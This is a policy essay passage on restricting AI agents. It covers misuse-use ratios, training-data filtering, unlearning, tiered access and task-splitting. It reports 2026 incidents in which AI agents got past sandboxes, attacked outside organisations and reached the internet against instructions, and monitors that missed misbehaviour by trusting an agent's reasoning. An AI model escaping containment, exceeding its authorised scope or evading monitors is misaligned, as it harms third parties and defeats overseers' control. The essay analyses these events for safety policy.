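Under the formula for risk reduction, the benefit of the limits depends on how much of the expected harm comes from attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all the harm from operators' agents comes through the agents' own actions (s = 1), nearly all operators comply (c = 0.9), and the limits stop most of the harm (e = 0.8). The limits then reduce harm from operators' agents by 72%. For attackers, suppose s = 0.7 and e = 0.8, but c is only 0.2 because most switch to unrestricted systems. The reduction is then about 11%. If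 operators' agents and attackers each account for half of the expected harm to infrastructure, the limits reduce the total by about 42%. If attackers account for 90%, the reduction is about 17%.

Nobody has a good estimate of that division. It could change as utilities give their own agents more control, which would increase the harm that limits can prevent.

### Do defenders need agents that act alone?

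Faster attacks give infrastructure operators a reason to want fewer limits on their own agents. If an operator reviews its security logs once a day, a three-day intrusion will still be under way at the next review, but a four-hour one has only a one-in-six chance of overlapping with a review. Even a team that watches the logs constantly may lose time if a person has to approve every response.

Much of AI's value to defenders doesn't depend on unsupervised action, however. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, mentions strengthening systems and improving threat detection. An agent with read-only access can look for weak passwords or flag a suspicious login. The argument for autonomy applies mainly to responding to threats after they are detected.

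For that stage, operators can let an agent take reversible actions and keep irreversible ones for people. Arya, quoted in *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (Aryan, 2026), supports letting agents act freely on low-risk tasks that are easy to undo, but requiring a person for anything consequential or irreversible. An agent could disconnect an office laptop or suspend an employee's account within seconds, and if it was wrong, the employee would lose an hour's work. Wiping a server should wait for approval, and disconnecting it from the network would often contain the intruder in the meantime.

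Whether an action is reversible depends on where it takes place. An agent can disconnect a laptop or a pump controller with the same command and reconnect either just as easily, but the laptop can stay offline all day, while the controller may be keeping a tank from running dry. As in the water plant example, an operator can safely delegate a disconnection if staff would notice and reverse a mistaken one before it did serious harm. For a pump controller, that depends on whether the pump keeps running safely without its connection.

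Attackers may also try to turn a defensive agent against its owner, which is another version of the confused-deputy problem. They could plant false signs of an intrusion so that the agent disconnects healthy machines until the company can no longer operate. Capping the number of machines the agent can isolate without a person's approval would limit the damage. For example, the cap might be five of the company's 200 office computers in an hour.

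Destruction of evidence is a particular danger because an intruder who gains control of a defensive agent may want to erase traces of the attack. ASD's ACSC recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. This delay barely hinders the defender, since deleting logs quickly does not stop an attack.

Some drastic physical actions, such as shutting down a machine before it overheats, can't wait for approval, but they don't need a language model. Plants already use safety systems that follow fixed rules and trigger a shutdown when temperature or pressure rises above a set level. Restricting the agent doesn't slow down these systems, which respond to measurements and don't have to interpret anything an attacker has written.

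The rule still leaves a gap when an irreversible decision is urgent, no fixed rule covers it and nobody is available to make it. Letting the agent decide would also be dangerous. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports the NCSC's concern that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions. A security executive quoted by Aryan advises companies to test how they would respond to an incident at 2 a.m. A large power company probably has staff on duty then, but a small water company may have to pay someone to be on call or accept that its agent will isolate what it can and wait until morning.

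## What happened when AI developers restricted their own agents in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each restricted their own agents in 2026, after some of those agents acted on the internet in ways nobody had asked for. These episodes are the closest thing to a real-world test of whether such limits are practical and what their drawbacks are. The developers were able to stop their agents, in most cases for days or weeks, but found it harder to keep running agents within their limits. Nearly all the evidence comes from training and testing, often with safeguards switched off, so it is only an indirect guide to ordinary use.

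### A model built for long tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use, saw behaviour that its tests had missed, and withdrew the model.

In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model got past its sandbox and submitted them to a public website, as the benchmark's instructions required. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but others working on the benchmark had already copied the method.

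OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something a person would have refused. It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it to alert the user. It also turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions.

To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed command would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage only because it timed out, so the low severity rating may partly reflect luck.

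OpenAI then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It did not state how long the pause had lasted or how much it had disrupted work. The disruption was probably modest, since only OpenAI's own staff lost access, and they presumably had other models to use.

### The summer pauses at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. This was close to the 2024 survey's definition of a capability restriction, except that OpenAI applied it to its own research. The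 company restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the pause began in late July and lasted two weeks. When OpenAI announced it on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. Early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest level of cyber danger was one reason for caution. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new security requirements, but *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) shows that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

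Much of OpenAI's work continued throughout the slowdown. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes a shift of resources towards safety, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products were continuing in mid-August.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This was six days after the large run restarted, but the delayed run was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's own development and release over several weeks, and at first it limited the model's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

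### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training on an offline search task reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that the company also decided never to resume training the model involved.

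This was the first unauthorised internet access that OpenAI had disclosed since tightening its controls in August. Kahn takes it as a sign that the tighter controls were insufficient. The new monitoring raised an alert, but the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. OpenAI's August procedure called for staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. Stopping the run after two and a half hours would be soon enough in the water plant example but far too late at PocketOS.

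OpenAI decided to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. The wider pause, which OpenAI announced on 25 September, may have lasted as little as six days. OpenAI described the restart as covering training and "internal inference" (its own running of the models), which suggests that customers had kept their access.

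After July, OpenAI reduced the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Its red-teaming agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the problems and decided to train its most advanced models without any live internet access.

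Agents in training still have browsers, code environments and tools for operating a computer, but they browse stored copies of web pages. This limit, which replaced the pause, has no end date. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not specify what improvements would justify restoring wider access.

In a pilot review earlier in the year, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's own tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially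 exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out harder routes. The company expects to "hit pause" again, according to Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

### Anthropic's narrower pauses

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. It stopped all such evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Internal evaluations restarted after a brief pause. Those run by outside partners had resumed by 31 August, after a pause of at most 39 days.

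Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by 31 August. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for a person to review them, and others for a better classifier. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that earlier in August, Anthropic had argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

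The evaluations resumed with more controls. In Anthropic's internal tests, a classifier now checks for attempts to probe or escape the environment. If it detects one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluators must work offline by default, confirm that the environment is isolated before each evaluation and monitor the agent as it runs.

They must also phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as factual claims like "You do not have internet access", which become false if enforcement fails. Anthropic had told Claude models that they had no internet access when they did, which may have encouraged them to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

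### Missing limits and failed limits

Some of these limits were missing when the agent needed them, and others were in place and failed.

| Case | Limit on outside access | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-task model | In place, but the model got past it | Monitoring, later strengthened |
| Hugging Face attack | In place, but the agents got past it | Usual safeguards off |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Intended, but left open by mistake | Cyber safeguards off |
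| OpenAI's search task, 20 September | In place, with a gap | Alert worked, automatic stop failed |

The distinction matters because e, the share of harmful actions that a limit stops, depends in practice on whether the operator has set up the limit correctly and on how well a correctly set-up limit withstands the agent. Anthropic's incidents are evidence about setup, but they provide little evidence about how well a sealed sandbox would have held, because Claude never had to break out of one. The Hugging Face attack is evidence about how well a correctly set-up limit withstands an agent. The September event involved both factors, since OpenAI had built a barrier but a configuration error left a gap in it.

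A persistent agent makes small errors more dangerous because it can try one way out after another. Suppose that 20 services connect a training system to the outside, each with an independent 98% chance of being secure. The chance that all 20 are secure is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With only five services, it rises to about 90%. These numbers are invented, but they help explain why OpenAI moved from securing its connections to removing them.

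The model's behaviour would still matter with better isolation. In July, Anthropic regarded its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In a later assessment, which added a fourth incident from January, Anthropic gave the models more of the blame. When researchers reran parts of the most serious case with clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

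### How often agents exceeded their scope

Incident reports don't show how common such behaviour is. Anthropic first found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but the agents in many of the other runs may have had no open connection and therefore no chance to misbehave in the same way.

In a test reported on 4 August, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The model took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%). It did not escape its sandbox, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

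AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, again with the developer's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%.

OpenAI found the opposite pattern in its own test, which it based on the Hugging Face attack. Sol tried to get into the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The two results can both be right because OpenAI counted attempts, while AISI counted completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness, and Astra is much more skilled than Sol. The settings also differed, and a model that has learned to leave one kind of target alone may still attack others, so passing a single test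 is weak grounds for loosening its permissions.

In late September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This restriction was more expensive than a pause in training because OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and would earn nothing from it until a release. The decision also shows that a developer can act on such a test before customers have the product.

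### What the restrictions cost

Neither company has published a dollar figure for the cost of a pause. OpenAI mentioned only "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only outside estimate, from experts who spoke to Fortune, is that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack, which is separate from the cost of a pause.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring that allowed work to resume takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, though this varies a good deal between tasks. A company that spends $5 million on running agents would pay about $1 million more to monitor them this way. That is a substantial permanent cost, but much smaller than the cost of not running the agents.

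The best evidence of how much staff time restrictions take comes from Anthropic and predates the July incidents. In April, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. These were general repairs, so only some of the staff time would count as time spent restricting agents.

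The pauses mostly hurt research and future products. They therefore show that a developer can get by without its own agents for a few weeks, but not what it would lose by permanently taking autonomy away from paying customers.

### From the test environment to ordinary use

In 2026, e was below 1 for several limits that capable engineers had designed, and OpenAI's August improvements did not remove the problem. We can't estimate the value of e from these failures, because that would require a count of the harmful actions that the limits stopped, and the companies mostly reported the ones that got through.

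There are reasons to expect better results in ordinary use than in cybersecurity evaluations, where evaluators tell a model to attack something, reward persistence and repeat the exercise thousands of times. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely unless someone has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

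Anthropic also checked its safeguards against its three main incidents. The cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and the automated reviewer in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. Blocking two of three is compatible with a true success rate of about 9% to 99%. A separate monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that relies on an agent's explanations can therefore fail when the agent does. Companies ran all these checks on their own products.

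Ordinary use is also harder to protect for other reasons. OpenAI can train a model on stored web pages, but a customer who wants an agent to book travel or answer email needs it to reach live services. The strictest limit of 2026 therefore can't be used for much of what people buy agents to do. OpenAI's long-task model also got past its sandbox while working on an ordinary programming problem, so cyber tests can't be blamed for every failure.

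Customers will notice some of the measures that replaced strict isolation. OpenAI warns that Astra's monitors may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but when another company's software is calling the model, the task stops. OpenAI has not published how often this happens, so outsiders cannot tell how much useful work the monitoring prevents.

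The pauses also provide almost no evidence about c, the share of harm on systems that comply. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the limits to hold, and they controlled the models and most of the environments they ran in. None of the year's pauses tested a limit against a user who intended harm and could switch to another system.

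## Can a dangerous capability be restricted without losing the useful ones?

A dangerous capability is hard to restrict on its own because it usually consists of skills that people also need for ordinary work. Security staff look for weaknesses in their own company's network much as an intruder would. Chemists use software that predicts toxicity to help them avoid making poisonous drugs. In 2021, two researchers altered one such program to favour toxicity, and within hours it had listed more than 40,000 toxins. Removing the program's ability to predict toxicity would have prevented this, but it would also have made the program worse at designing safe drugs.

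Some experts in the 2024 survey doubted the limits because restricting a dangerous capability could also remove useful ones. A developer can try to separate dangerous uses from useful ones by changing the model's knowledge, the actions it can take with tools, or who may use it. Each approach prevents different useful work.

### The misuse-use trade-off

Nearly every measure against misuse also hinders some legitimate use. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call this the misuse-use trade-off and warn that restricting capabilities may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. They count only intentional harm as misuse, so their analysis excludes operators' accidents.

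They assess a measure with two ratios. The value ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from legitimate use:

value ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

The targetedness ratio compares how strongly the measure affects each:

targetedness ratio = (% of misuses affected / % of uses affected) × (average effect on those misuses / average effect on those uses)

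Multiplying the two gives the harm prevented divided by the value lost. If the result is above 1, the measure does more good than damage, leaving aside the cost of running it. (One sentence in the paper defines targetedness the other way up, but the equation is as given here.)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's agents do a million legitimate jobs a month, worth £10 each, and 100 harmful jobs that each cause £20,000 of damage. Legitimate use is then worth £10 million a month and misuse does £2 million of damage, a value ratio of 0.2. The company is considering whether to switch off code execution for everyone or to stop agents from probing computer networks without the owner's permission.

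| | No code execution | No probing without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful jobs affected | 90% | 60% |
| Legitimate jobs affected | 30% | 1% |
| Harm removed from each affected harmful job | 50% | 50% |
| Value removed from each affected legitimate job | 60% | 60% |
| Targetedness ratio | 2.5 | 50 |
| Harm prevented per month | £900,000 | £600,000 |
| Value lost per month | £1,800,000 | £60,000 |
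| Harm prevented / value lost | 0.5 | 10 |

The blunt limit prevents more harm than the targeted one, but it destroys twice as much value as it saves. The targeted limit leaves society £540,000 a month better off.

But a higher ratio doesn't always mean a better measure. If each harmful job did £200,000 of damage, the blunt limit would have a ratio of only 5, compared with 100 for the targeted one. Yet its net benefit would be £7.2 million a month, compared with £5.9 million, because it would affect more of the harmful jobs. When the damage per job is great enough, the extra harm that a blunt limit prevents outweighs the extra legitimate work it blocks.

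This matters for catastrophic risks, where the value ratio depends on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss. If the company's only worry were a catastrophe costing £100 billion, switching off code execution would break even when the agents had about a 1 in 2,100 chance of causing it in a given year. Nobody can estimate such a probability well enough to tell whether a real product is above or below that threshold. The trade-off is therefore more useful for comparing two limits on the same product than for proving that either is worthwhile.

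Anderljung and Hazell think capability restrictions are easiest to justify when the potential harm is large, other measures are inadequate and a targeted restriction is available. They expect such restrictions to be less precise than measures taken later, because a developer who limits a model does not yet know how a particular customer will use it. A company that screens DNA orders, by contrast, can examine the actual sequence and buyer.

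A developer can lose fewer useful capabilities by restricting only the models capable enough to be dangerous. AI companies' safety policies do this by promising restrictions once a model crosses a capability threshold, and a 2024 Carnegie Endowment essay calls such promises "if-then commitments". Users of less capable models lose nothing, but this only postpones the problem for the most capable models, which are also likely to be the most useful.

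Even a well-targeted limit will mostly affect honest people when misuse is rare. In the example, the rule against probing networks interrupts 10,000 legitimate jobs and 60 harmful ones, or about 168 interruptions for every harmful job it catches. A person reviewing them all could easily slip into the habitual approval described earlier.

### Removing knowledge from the model

Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by filtering the text used to train several language models with 6.9 billion parameters. (This is a different O'Brien from the lead author of *Deployment Corrections*.)

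The filter first flagged documents containing two or more terms from a list of warning words about dual-use biology. The strict version discarded all of them, about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase of training and restored those it labeled harmless. This reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

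The filtered models knew much less about dual-use biology and did no worse on tests of unrelated skills. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on biological text related to the hazards. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, covering about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). That was more than ten times as much as models given safeguards only after their original training could withstand.

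The experiment used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the models were weaker than other open models of similar size. The questions were also fairly easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, close to the score of about 50% at which the researchers stopped training their unfiltered model. They also used stricter versions of the test, but even those measure factual recall, which is very different from the ability to carry out laboratory work.

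Keeping unrelated skills intact is also a fairly low standard, since the useful skills most at risk are those closest to the dangerous ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried the harder task of removing medicine from a model while keeping biology. They filtered individual tokens from the training data, which let them remove a medical passage and keep the rest of the document. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing.

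The model trained this way scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost only a little of its skill in biology and none in subjects further away, though this may not hold for models of other sizes.

But medicine is itself useful, and the model lost its medical ability completely. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a convenient substitute for dangerous skills, which their models were too small to have. A developer who removed real dual-use virology would take it away from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. Better filters can protect the skills around the target, but not the legitimate uses of the target itself. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used an existing test to define the boundary and did not try to decide where it should be.

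Filtering probably works better against some dangers than others. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suspect that it works for precise scientific knowledge, which appears in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. It may also work poorly against hacking. A developer could remove manuals on attacking computers, but finding a flaw in software also takes ordinary programming and reasoning, which a model learns from much of its training text.

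The other way to remove knowledge is machine unlearning, which alters a finished model. RMU, one of the leading methods, retrains a model so that its internal representations of unwanted material become random while those of other material stay much the same. This is far cheaper than training a new model, but the effect does not last. According to O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, earlier attempts at tamper-resistant safeguards consistently failed within several hundred steps of further training.

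Research from 2026 has been no more encouraging about unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous skills. It also reports the conclusion that existing methods mostly hide knowledge without removing it. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) examined several well-known methods and found that none could prevent relearning once the attacker tried a wide enough range of training settings. Some had seemed to slow relearning, but only when the attacker trained the model gently.

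A business could even remove an unlearning-style safeguard by accident when it adapts a model to its own documents. When O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained their models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, circuit breaking, another safeguard added after training, quickly stopped working. The filtered models still lacked the biological knowledge.

Filtering is more durable than unlearning, but how much more is uncertain. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document-level filtering took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU, an unlearning method, while undoing their best token-level filter took 13 times as much. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues also filtered whole documents and found an advantage of more than tenfold. The two teams filtered out different subjects, used models of different sizes and compared filtering with different safeguards, so the tenfold figure may not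 apply elsewhere.

Even if filtering takes ten times as much computing to undo as a weaker safeguard, the added cost to an attacker can be small. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two processors for four retraining attacks, or 8.5 processor-hours each. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) round this up to ten hours and estimate the cost at about $50. By that estimate, filtering would raise the attacker's cost from about $5 to $50.

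Computing may not be an attacker's main expense, though. The attacker also needs suitable training text and the skill to use it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used a hazard dataset and tests that had cost more than $200,000 to create. They suggest that gathering truly dangerous material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. If so, filtering would stop many novices, but a well-funded group with its own specialists could probably undo it.

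Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences, for which suitable data are easier to get. Developers of such models already use filtering as their main safeguard. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. In the largest models, performance on viral proteins fell substantially while performance on other proteins barely changed, which is close to what a targeted limit should achieve.

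The filter's effect could also be reversed for at most about $80 of computing, by training the largest model on the missing proteins. Most of the lost performance involved a single family of viruses, and for some other families the filter made almost no difference to predictions about mutations. A filter can therefore lower average performance while achieving very little in some dangerous areas.

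Researchers are looking for ways to make relearning harder. *DETER* (2026) uses the dangerous text that a filter would discard, but suppresses the model's learning of it during training to try to make the subject harder to teach later. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that filtering alone can't guarantee slow relearning, because how quickly a model can learn something depends on more than whether it already knows it. The paper gives a mathematical example in which a model starts with none of the excluded information and still learns it in one training step.

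Durability matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. A company that hosts its model controls how customers can retrain it, so a less durable method of removing knowledge may be good enough. That method would then reduce harm from the model's advice, which limits on tools do little to prevent.

But a model can regain missing knowledge without retraining if somebody supplies it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. A search tool could supply such passages, so giving a filtered model web access may partly undo the filtering. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues point out that the user could use the search tool directly, which limits how much the model adds. This is less reassuring when the user can find the passages but needs the model to explain them. Circuit breaking stopped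 the models from using the passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and supplied text.

### Limiting types of action

An operator can restrict a model's tools without changing what the model knows. A list of approved products is the obvious way to do this, but it separates useful actions from harmful ones poorly. Several search services let an agent do the same thing, so banning one achieves little. A single product may also permit several actions, as the GitHub connector mentioned earlier does, so approving it may allow too much.

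*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a framework that counts actions as capabilities, recommends setting controls by type of action. It divides actions into three groups. Cognitive actions include planning and delegating work to other agents. Interactions are dealings with people and outside systems, such as searching the internet or making a payment. Operational actions include running code, managing files and changing system settings. Because controls apply to types of action, an existing rule for payments also covers a new payment service.

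These categories alone are still too broad to separate harmful uses from useful ones. The action types below come from the framework, and the rest is invented.

| Type of action | Ordinary use | Harmful use | Possible narrower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business transactions | Paying a supplier | Paying a fraudster | Only payees that the firm has approved |
| Internet and search access | Checking a price | Following instructions planted on a page | Only listed websites |
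| Code execution | Analysing sales figures | Attacking another company's computers | No network connection while code runs |
| System management | Creating an account for a new employee | Creating an account for an intruder | A manager confirms every new account |

Each narrower limit depends on a fact about the job, such as which suppliers the firm pays, that the firm knows and the model's developer does not. This is a good reason for operators to set detailed limits themselves and for developers to make that easy. A developer choosing one rule for every customer would end up with something closer to the blunt limit in the earlier example.

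The framework also includes "computer use", in which an agent operates a mouse and keyboard as a person would. This can let the agent get around restrictions on the other categories. An agent with no payment tool can still pay somebody if it controls a browser logged in to the firm's bank. To prevent this, the firm would have to restrict the bank account itself or block the agent's browser from accessing it.

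Two hypothetical agents show how the framework would vary the burden on operators. For a research agent that plans, converses and searches the web, the operator has to assess 38 possible risks. Ten are serious and likely enough to need controls, and the operator has to adopt 17 controls for them. A programming agent, which can also run code and manage systems, has 48 possible risks, of which 25 need controls. Part of the difference is due to the second operator's greater caution. The framework's developers leave empirical testing of the risks and controls to future work, so the examples don't show how much harm the controls prevent or how much useful work they block.

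### Different access for different users

When the same action is legitimate for one person and criminal for another, a developer can limit the capability to vetted users, an approach called tiered access. Anderljung and Hazell suggest hosting the drug-discovery program online and blocking any output above a certain level of toxicity. Researchers working on antidotes could apply for approval to see the blocked results.

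Some leading AI companies now restrict dangerous capabilities without having to remove them from the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards, and OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions. Because the capabilities can remain in the model, these restrictions protect the public only while the safeguards work and the model stays on computers that the company controls.

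A company could give the public a model that lacks the dangerous capability. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model during training. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep it in a version for trusted users. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest filtering the knowledge out of the model and letting only trusted users connect the model to a database that contains it. A member of the public who got around the model's refusals would then gain much less, because the model would not contain the dangerous knowledge.

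Whether vetting is worthwhile depends largely on the value of the blocked work. In the earlier example, the rule against probing networks cost £60,000 a month in lost work. Suppose vetting restores 80% of this work but lets through 5% of the blocked harm. Honest users regain £48,000 a month and victims suffer £30,000 more harm, so vetting is worthwhile only if it costs less than £18,000 a month. Security work is probably worth more than the average job. If each blocked job were worth £100 instead of £10, honest users would regain £480,000, and the company could spend up to £450,000 a month on vetting.

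Another argument for tiered access in cybersecurity is that defenders can use the same skill to find and fix flaws before attackers reach them. This benefit depends on who gets access. A large bank can easily prove it has a security team, but volunteers who maintain widely used free software may find this harder. Academics may also struggle to get access, which Anderljung and Hazell warn would reduce society's ability to understand the models' limitations.

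Identity is also an imperfect guide to intent. A vetted employee may have bad intentions or lose a password to somebody who does. Anderljung and Hazell therefore recommend looking at users' behaviour over time too. A single suspicious request may be innocent, but a user who makes many deserves investigation. The two also suggest keeping some details of the detection methods secret, because people can avoid a rule more easily if they know what triggers it. Honest users may then struggle to understand or appeal against a decision.

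### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

Every targeted limit depends on some feature that distinguishes harmful work from ordinary work. A person can hide that feature by splitting a harmful task into requests that each look ordinary, such as a textbook question and a routine piece of programming. The purpose becomes apparent only when someone combines the results.

In the earlier example, the rule against probing networks affected 60% of harmful jobs and 1% of legitimate ones. Suppose an attacker splits each harmful job into ten jobs that look like everybody else's. Each piece then has a 1% chance of being stopped, the same as a legitimate job, and the rule has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of stopping at least one of the ten. If stopping one piece still removes half the harm, the rule now prevents about £96,000 of harm a month instead of £600,000. It still costs honest users £60,000, so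 the ratio of harm prevented to cost falls from 10 to 1.6.

The company could tighten the rule, but to have a 60% chance of stopping at least one piece, it would have to stop nearly 9% of all jobs that look ordinary. The value lost would rise to about £526,000 a month, almost as much as the £600,000 of harm prevented.

Dividing a task into pieces can weaken each kind of limit in a different way. A filter that removes specialised biology leaves the general biology that many of the pieces require. A limit on types of action may permit every piece, for example when one agent reads private files and another sends email. Under tiered access, the public version of a model will answer requests that seem to need no special permission. Spreading the requests across several accounts or companies also makes the pattern harder for any one company to see.

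Dividing a task makes more work for the attacker, however, who has to know which pieces the task needs, judge whether the answers are right and combine them. Experts can do this more easily than novices, who need the most help with these steps. Some tasks also contain a piece that looks dangerous however the attacker phrases it, and blocking that piece may be enough to stop the whole attempt. The calculation above therefore overstates the risk from novices, though it may be about right for skilled attackers.

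Companies can examine requests together to detect a dangerous task that has been split into pieces. For example, the monitor OpenAI added for its long-task model follows a whole session. This approach works best when the pieces belong to one session or account. Linking accounts requires identity checks and long-term records of what people ask, which reduces customers' privacy.

### Do limits on action avoid the problem?

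Supporters of limits on autonomy and tools can reply that withholding a tool doesn't require an operator to separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. An agent with no way to make payments can't send money to a fraudster, whatever knowledge its model contains.

Limiting an agent's access works well when the operator knows what the agent's job is. If the water company's agent only has to predict pump failures, read-only access affects almost none of its legitimate work, even if the model knows a lot about damaging pumps. In terms of the misuse-use trade-off, the limit therefore has an extremely high targetedness ratio. The same is true of limits on many agents that answer customers, process invoices or summarise documents.

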